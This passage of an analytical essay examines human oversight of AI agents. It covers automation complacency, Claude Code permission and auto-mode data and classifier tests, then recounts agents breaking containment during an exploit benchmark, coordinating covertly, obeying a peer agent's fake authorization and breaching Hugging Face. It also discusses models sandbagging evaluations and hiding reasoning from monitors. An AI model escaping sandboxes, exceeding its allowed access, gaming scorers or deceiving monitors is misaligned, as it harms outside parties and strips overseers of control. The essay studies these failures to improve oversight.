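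Thinking Machines Lab treats live steering as an open problem. *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the lab announced the model, offered several $100,000 grants for research on interactivity. One suggested topic was how people can follow an agent's progress on a long task and steer it live, including how to train and test models for this.

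## Do engineers use the control their tools give them?

A stop button gives an engineer control only if she notices that she needs it. Long before coding agents existed, researchers had reason to doubt that people would notice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers who automate an industrial plant leave its operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought that automation made people bad at both.

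### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay effective at watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

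Companies also install automation because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct the fault. The agent that lowers the learning rate hides the damaged pages in the same way. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient.

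Taking over is also difficult without a recent sense of what the system has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who answers a prompt about a run she last looked at three hours ago hasn't had that preparation.

A permission prompt removes part of the vigilance problem, because the agent waits for an answer and the engineer doesn't have to catch a brief signal. But if nearly all the requests are harmless, she still has to spot a rare harmful one in a long series.

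Automation complacency is psychologists' term for the tendency to check an automatic system too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their own work competes with the automated task for attention. An engineer who writes code while agents run in other windows is in that position. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not get rid of it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Similarly, drivers who use adaptive cruise control can take longer to respond to hazards, according to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*,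 an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Bainbridge describes a study in which people did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An engineer who reads every step of a reliable agent's work may likewise lose more time than she saves. But she benefits from checking less only if she drops the checks she can safely skip.

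### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

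Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve or refuse each action, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Declining attention could produce the same figures. Perhaps the experienced user got tired of the prompts, turned them off and now reacts only to obvious trouble. She would still interrupt more often, because she has no other way to stop the agent. If the agent goes wrong in 12 of every 100 turns, a new user who stops six of these mistakes at a prompt and five by interrupting catches 11. An experienced user who has turned off the prompts and stops nine by interrupting catches two fewer, although she interrupts almost twice as often.

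People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Anthropic had a Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32 per cent share is the same for new and experienced users, experienced users correct the agent in about 3 per cent of turns and new users in about 1.6 per cent.

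Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving every action. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

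Some of Anthropic's other data favour the more optimistic reading. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had become careless, more tasks should have failed, unless better models made up for it. But a Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded, and it could have missed the same mistakes as the staff.

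Data from customers who build their own agents on Claude are less reassuring. People were involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the work where mistakes might be hardest to spot later. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, though nobody knows how often it asked at the right moment.

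Approvals and interruptions can't establish which reading is correct, because they don't show how many of the agent's mistakes each group of users missed.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

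Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If engineers approve 97 per cent, they refuse 300. Those 300 could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10 | 290 | 97% | 100% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |

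A perfect reviewer would approve more requests than either of the others, so good oversight of a well-behaved agent should produce a high approval rate. Reviewers who refused 3 per cent of requests at random would almost never catch all ten harmful ones, and would catch none about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Measuring how closely real reviewers resemble these random ones requires knowing which requests were harmful.

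Users' responses to plans are more informative. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They probably reject some of these because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake, but the rejections show that users are willing to say no when asked about the direction of the work.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have also turned off some prompts, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by telling the tool not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks. Turning off prompts could be sensible in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, but on a computer with access to the company's cluster, it leaves the engineer dependent on the model behaving well.

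### How auto mode replaces the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. In October, the company announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

Auto mode has software review the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post by the company's engineers, explains the process:

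1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those that match a narrow allow rule. The harness ignores any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, examines everything else, including terminal commands and connections to websites. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about the actions that the first one flagged.
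4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. In one incident at Anthropic, it flagged commands that would have stopped processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

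These rules protect the engineer's files and cluster better than they protect her experiment. If the agent lowers the learning rate in a settings file inside the project folder, the edit goes ahead at step 2 without reaching the classifier. The classifier might stop the agent from restarting the run, because its default rules cover jobs that the agent didn't create. But it wouldn't block the restart because the two runs' learning rates differed, unless the engineer had said in a message that they must match. A manual prompt would at least have given her a chance to notice the change.

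### Testing auto mode against people

Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it only recorded the answer.

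The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every swapped prompt was harmful, so the experiment, unlike an approval rate, measures how often people catch harmful commands. It also suggests that having inattentive people review the commands the classifier lets through would achieve little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5 per cent.

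The testers had less reason to be careful than engineers doing their own work, because they had no code or data to lose. They might reasonably have approved commands in a disposable environment that they would refuse on their own computers. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favoured a classifier designed to recognise such commands. And a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

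The testers also got worse as they answered more prompts, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's performance stayed the same. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline, but fatigue may not explain all of it, because people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

A much smaller test used 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work at Anthropic. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.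 The engineer who made the request knows what she meant, so this is the kind of mistake she should be best at catching, if she reads the prompt.

The second comparison with people uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

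These percentages describe flagged sessions only, and they could mislead if the systems flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 500 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have 12 seriously harmful sessions (2.4 per cent of 500) and manual approval about six. The systems may well have flagged both modes equally readily, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the totals needed to check. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because the work was risky.

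The outside tests don't compare auto mode with people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, attacks on the latest models succeeded less than once in a thousand attempts, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves and the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

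Anthropic commissioned these tests and chose which results to publish, and it benefits when people let its agents run for longer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got through. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, in which the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to download a package that secretly sends out the user's data. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

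There is good evidence that the classifier is better than a bored reviewer at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but not that it is better than an engineer who cares about the result and has only a few decisions to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What developers do to supervise agents

Usage records show when people click or interrupt, but not what they are trying to achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The three researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The hour-long interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

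Before the agent started work, developers gave it project instructions and lists of forbidden actions. They also planned with it, often splitting a task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the most important part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. Developers reviewed the result afterwards, and they talked about this form of oversight most.

They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't need to, because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and they could check its output. When developers did notice trouble, it was often from indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. This fits Anthropic's finding that many interruptions happen because Claude is slow or has stopped responding. Such signs would not have revealed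 the lowered learning rate, because that run was going smoothly.

The developers had difficulties at each stage. They couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and they found it hard to put everything they wanted into words. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One developer reported having to stop the agent, change the prompt and start again because giving it the right context didn't get it back on track. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code, which is consistent with the loss of comprehension found in experiments with students. They also had to review the code again after each fix, in case the agent had changed other parts.

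They coped by taking shortcuts, each of which could let the bad repair through:

| Shortcut | What it saves | How it could fail in the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the work | Reading the code | The agent departs from a sound plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | No test compares the two runs' learning rates |
| Skimming the output or summary | Reading either closely | The summary says, correctly, that the loss is falling |
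| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Learning the subject | An engineer new to training runs doesn't know why the rates must match |

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than people can examine. That is fair, but the last shortcut is different. Skimming can make sense when an engineer knows where mistakes are likely. In an unfamiliar area she doesn't know this, so she checks least where she is least able to judge the agent's work. One developer had read every line of a feature they released in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and every line "looked legit" to them.

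Developers also checked the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of their part of a larger system because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is some evidence that developers chose to check less deliberately rather than because they lost interest.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, reached a similar conclusion from field observations and a survey. Vibe coding means accepting an agent's code without examining it closely. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues' summary of the findings, experienced developers rarely do this because they don't trust code that an agent produces in one attempt. Instead, they steer the agent repeatedly and edit its output. Ferris and Bonilla say these developers control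 agents by prompting, approving plans and validating results.

In both studies, professionals exercised much of their control before and after the agent acted. Both are limited evidence of what people do today. The interviews relied on developers' own accounts, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. Most interviewees worked for one well-funded company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. An agent that runs overnight leaves much more to review in the morning, and the engineer can't count on catching its mistakes between short steps.

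### When a tool should ask

The previous section's rule for when an agent should ask depended partly on *d*, the chance that the engineer would notice a mistake if asked. Its examples assumed that *d* was 50 per cent, but the experiment with testers suggests that it can be much lower and that it falls as prompts accumulate. If *d* is 17 per cent, as it was for the testers early in a session, asking before the agent deletes the only copy of the web pages saves 1.7 hours on average instead of five. If *d* is 5 per cent, as it was after 50 prompts, asking saves half an hour.

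Every unnecessary prompt therefore takes time to answer and makes the engineer less likely to read the next important one. An engineer with her own data at risk would probably notice more than the testers did, but there is no reason to think her attention wouldn't decline too. A tool should ask the engineer only when her answer could change what happens, and use read-only storage or a classifier to block actions that nobody should approve.

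People are willing to reject plans, which suggests that the agent should ask about the direction of the work before committing to it. The question should also require a decision, unlike "Allow this edit?", which people can approve without thinking. For the unstable run, the agent could say that the other run uses the old learning rate, and ask whether to change both runs or keep looking for the cause. Claude Code already does something like this, since 35 per cent of its stops are to offer a choice between approaches. The question should come with evidence, such as the loss chart and a sample of recent pages, because an engineer returning from other work has lost track of how the run is going.

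Because developers rarely watch agents in real time, a tool shouldn't rely on them to interrupt at the right moment. Long tasks need planned stops, like those in the overnight policy, and tools such as Hedwig shouldn't learn from approvals the engineer gave without reading. A tool could also reverse the roles, an option that *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends considering. The engineer would set the learning rates herself, and the agent would warn her if they didn't match.

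Developers of such tools could measure *d* directly. With the engineer's agreement, a harness could occasionally ask her to approve a harmful action that it would never carry out. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted requests could have the same effect if the engineer mistook them for the agent's own, so the harness would have to identify each one as soon as she answered. They would also have to be rare, since each one adds to the prompts that wear down her attention.

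## Is it enough for people to set the goals and judge the results?

An engineer who can't follow every action her agents take can still decide what they work on and whether to accept their results. Laboratories describe their control over AI research in similar terms. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and releasing its systems. That may well be true, but people can keep making these decisions while knowing less and less about the work behind them.

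The table separates four things a person can control, using the experiment with the new web pages as an example.

| What a person controls | Example | What she can catch | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Approving a new learning rate | A destructive or plainly mistaken command | Harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps |
| Plans | Approving a search for the cause of the jump in the loss | A bad approach, before the agent spends anything on it | Later departures from the plan |
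| Results | Accepting the comparison of the two models | Weak evidence and overstated claims | Anything the agent did that left the result looking normal |
| A research programme | Deciding whether to train a large model on the pages | A project that isn't worth its cost or its risk | Faults that nobody reports |

Decisions about a programme depend on information from the other levels. If the agent lowers the learning rate overnight and the engineer accepts the comparison, the head of the laboratory may spend millions on training with the wrong data, and the summary wouldn't show the mistake. But an engineer who judges every command correctly may still help build a model that the laboratory shouldn't build.

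### How much work people can review

Suppose agents do *N* workdays of work for every human workday, and checking the work takes a fraction *r* of the time the agents spent on it. Reviewing everything then takes

*N* × *r*

human workdays for each day that people work. OpenAI's figure for *N* was 3.1 in August. OpenAI doesn't report a value for *r*, so assume that an hour of agent work takes 15 minutes to check, which makes *r* 0.25. Full review would take 3.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.78 of a day and leave each person less than two hours for everything else. If *N* doubles to 6.2, full review takes 1.55 days out of every day, which is impossible. The 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher that OpenAI reported in the autumn would already give 1.43.

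The result depends heavily on *r*. eWeek points out that OpenAI's figure includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. Much of that time may be spent waiting or on discarded attempts that nobody needs to read closely. If *r* were only 0.1, people could review everything until *N* reached 10. But some research takes nearly as long to check as to do, and people couldn't review all of it even at an *N* of 3.1. Better tools can lower *r*, but if *N* keeps growing, a laboratory eventually has to change how it reviews, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

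| Choice | What the laboratory gives up |
|---|---|
| Run fewer agents or hire more reviewers | Speed or money |
| Review a random sample | Any check on the rest. With half of each day for review, an *N* of 6.2 and an *r* of 0.25, people could read about a third of the work |
| Review whatever looks risky | The chance to find faults that look ordinary |
| Review only the results | Knowledge of what the agents did to get them |
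| Have AI review the work | Some independence, because the reviewer may share the agents' faults, and people's own familiarity with the work |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of more than a thousand of its agents. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

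The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a target program with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know how capable its models were, including a research model it never intended to release, so it ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other.

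Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

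The agents' attack on Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer and checked only the flag.

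People had therefore set a clear goal and chosen how to judge the result, but neither would have revealed the attack. An agent that did the task properly and one that broke into another company could have submitted the same flag. People reading the scores might have concluded that the model was better at ExploitGym than it was.

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, and some refused to take part. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, writing in its reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived. Asking for permission didn't help because the agent accepted it from another agent that had no authority to give it.

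### Warnings that people saw

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the breach the next day.

By then OpenAI's staff had already seen several warning signs, which OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident:

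- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response didn't know how important the message board was.

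The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed. The people who responded on 27 June were on the loop, since they could watch the run and call for a halt. They had much of the relevant information but did not understand what it meant, and no rule required them to stop while they found out.

OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, though, if the responders had classed the alert as routine.

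The company also made other changes:

- AI monitors must read the agents' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- New rules say when staff should escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Agents that run untrusted code work in more isolated environments.
- Training rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

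OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically. This would be faster than waiting for an engineer, and shutdowns would no longer depend on a decision that people got wrong in June.

### Autonomy or poor containment?

OpenAI's account gives good reasons to blame poor containment. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, the customer version of the harness and its instructions reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, these results come from the company's own tests after the incident. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the monitors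 may do less well against behaviour that nobody has seen before.

But containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to leave their sandbox. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. METR didn't investigate this because OpenAI had limited METR's inquiry to a few weeks and seven questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine such causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's report, although METR says the text mentions anything important that was removed.

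Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent further containment failures. Events in September support this argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's advanced models gained internet access during training on 20 September, although the company had spent two months strengthening its controls. OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents OpenAI assigned to look for weaknesses in these services found some in almost every one.

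People had chosen both the problem and the method for the agents in July, so the agents weren't doing autonomous research, and the incident can't show that an AI system would misbehave if it chose its own research questions. It is evidence against leaving agents alone for days with a difficult goal and a simple score. An engineer working with a single agent would probably have noticed when it stopped attacking its target and started looking for accounts at another company. But tens of thousands of agents were running at once, and nobody could have followed them all. Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, and they continued for days because nobody was following their work.

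### Decisions to pause

OpenAI's decisions after the incident show that people can still intervene in a whole programme. On 20 July, the company shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained the new safeguards on 18 August and gave a further reason for them, which was early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. When OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

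In late September, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed on 1 October, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. The company now trains these models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead of giving them internet access. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

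OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). People judged the result and rejected it before customers could use the model, which is how this kind of control should work. But it depends on the tests, and OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. This suggests that a model might also pass a test it should have failed.

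These decisions are strong evidence that people at OpenAI can stop work that matters to the company, even when doing so sets it back considerably. But both pauses followed incidents. A pause limits further harm once somebody knows there is a problem, and in July it was the victim who reported the breach.

A pause may also stop less work than its name suggests. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra. The following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the share for other models grew by 17.2 per cent. According to OpenAI, the increase made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as the Astra class:

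| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

By this estimate, the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The figures cover one week, and OpenAI infers the connection from their timing and from what its researchers said. Moving the work may still have made it safer, since the other models didn't have Astra's suspected abilities. But restricting a single model would have done very little to slow AI research as a whole. People making decisions at programme level have to specify what happens to the computing power, as well as which runs must stop.

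The burden of such restrictions also limits how long a laboratory will keep them. Before OpenAI announced its new policy, Steven Adler, a former researcher there, doubted that the safety gained by cutting AI data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company acting alone. According to InfoCom, he thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever they were. OpenAI's stored web pages ease part of this problem by letting the models keep training on web tasks, but a laboratory whose rivals accept no such limits still faces competitive pressure.

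### Pachocki's warning about monitoring

On 6 September, the day OpenAI published its figures on research agents, its chief scientist published an essay about the dangers of this progress. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development if the field continues on its current path. He argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, so developers can't assume the systems will apply human principles in unfamiliar situations. The agents in July, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits.

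OpenAI checks how models behave in such situations mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads the model's written reasoning. The method relies on the idea that a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in its reasoning if developers reward it for its results and never for how that reasoning looks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several laboratories, recommended the method but said that it let some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Later that year, OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The accompanying research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that changes in training or simply larger systems might undermine the method.

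Pachocki, who co-authored both papers, now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal calculations will help, but he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

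He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until outside auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards. He also says that the main challenge in automating AI research is keeping people part of the process.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) calls this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It is only partly circular, because a careful laboratory may have to defend itself against systems it didn't build. But every laboratory can use the same argument, and if they all do, each gives the others a reason to hurry.

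### Automated monitoring and human judgement

Despite these problems, automated monitoring lets people oversee far more work than they could review themselves. If a monitor flags 2 per cent of the agents' work and people check only that, then with an *N* of 6.2 and an *r* of 0.25 they need 0.02 × 1.55 ≈ 0.03 of a workday, or about 15 minutes. Ten times as much work would take them about two and a half hours to check. Boredom also doesn't make a monitor less accurate, as it can a human reviewer. OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the July agents before the breach is plausible, even if its test favoured the monitors.

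METR's investigation shows why people need AI to review work on this scale and what they lose by depending on it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each from one agent. Many ran to several million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript had been only that long, reading them all full-time would have taken one person more than 30 years. The three investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

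The investigators found that these analysts had much worse judgement than a human researcher. One missed a large amount of data, and another described differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One, for example, failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively and with malicious intent. Sol had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so it wasn't a fully independent reviewer. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

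They couldn't easily correct the analysts because they hadn't read most of the material themselves. For example, they learned only on their third visit that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. These were experts who had gone to OpenAI specifically to understand the incident. A research director who sees only a weekly summary from such analysts would find it even harder to know when to doubt the summary.

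This is a practical form of the argument that people gain judgement through contact with the work. OpenAI's figures suggest that this contact is shrinking. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Questions in one of the main support channels also declined. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and researchers do benefit when they get answers sooner, but the engineers who ran the sessions may no longer hear which faults keep coming back.

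None of this proves that their judgement has got worse, because OpenAI's figures measure requests for help, not how well anyone diagnoses a fault. The team that stopped its sessions did so to work on other improvements, which might teach its members just as much. And the staff who let the run continue on 27 June had been dealing with the agents directly, so contact with the work doesn't guarantee good judgement.

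A laboratory could guard against both problems by having people read a small random sample of agents' work in full, whether or not a monitor has flagged it. On the assumptions above, a 2 per cent sample would take each person another 15 minutes a day. Reading it would let engineers estimate how many common faults the monitor misses and keep them familiar with what agents ordinarily do, but it wouldn't reliably find rare, serious faults. If one task in 1,000 contains a serious fault that the monitor can't detect, people who read 500 tasks have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39), and they would still have to recognise it.
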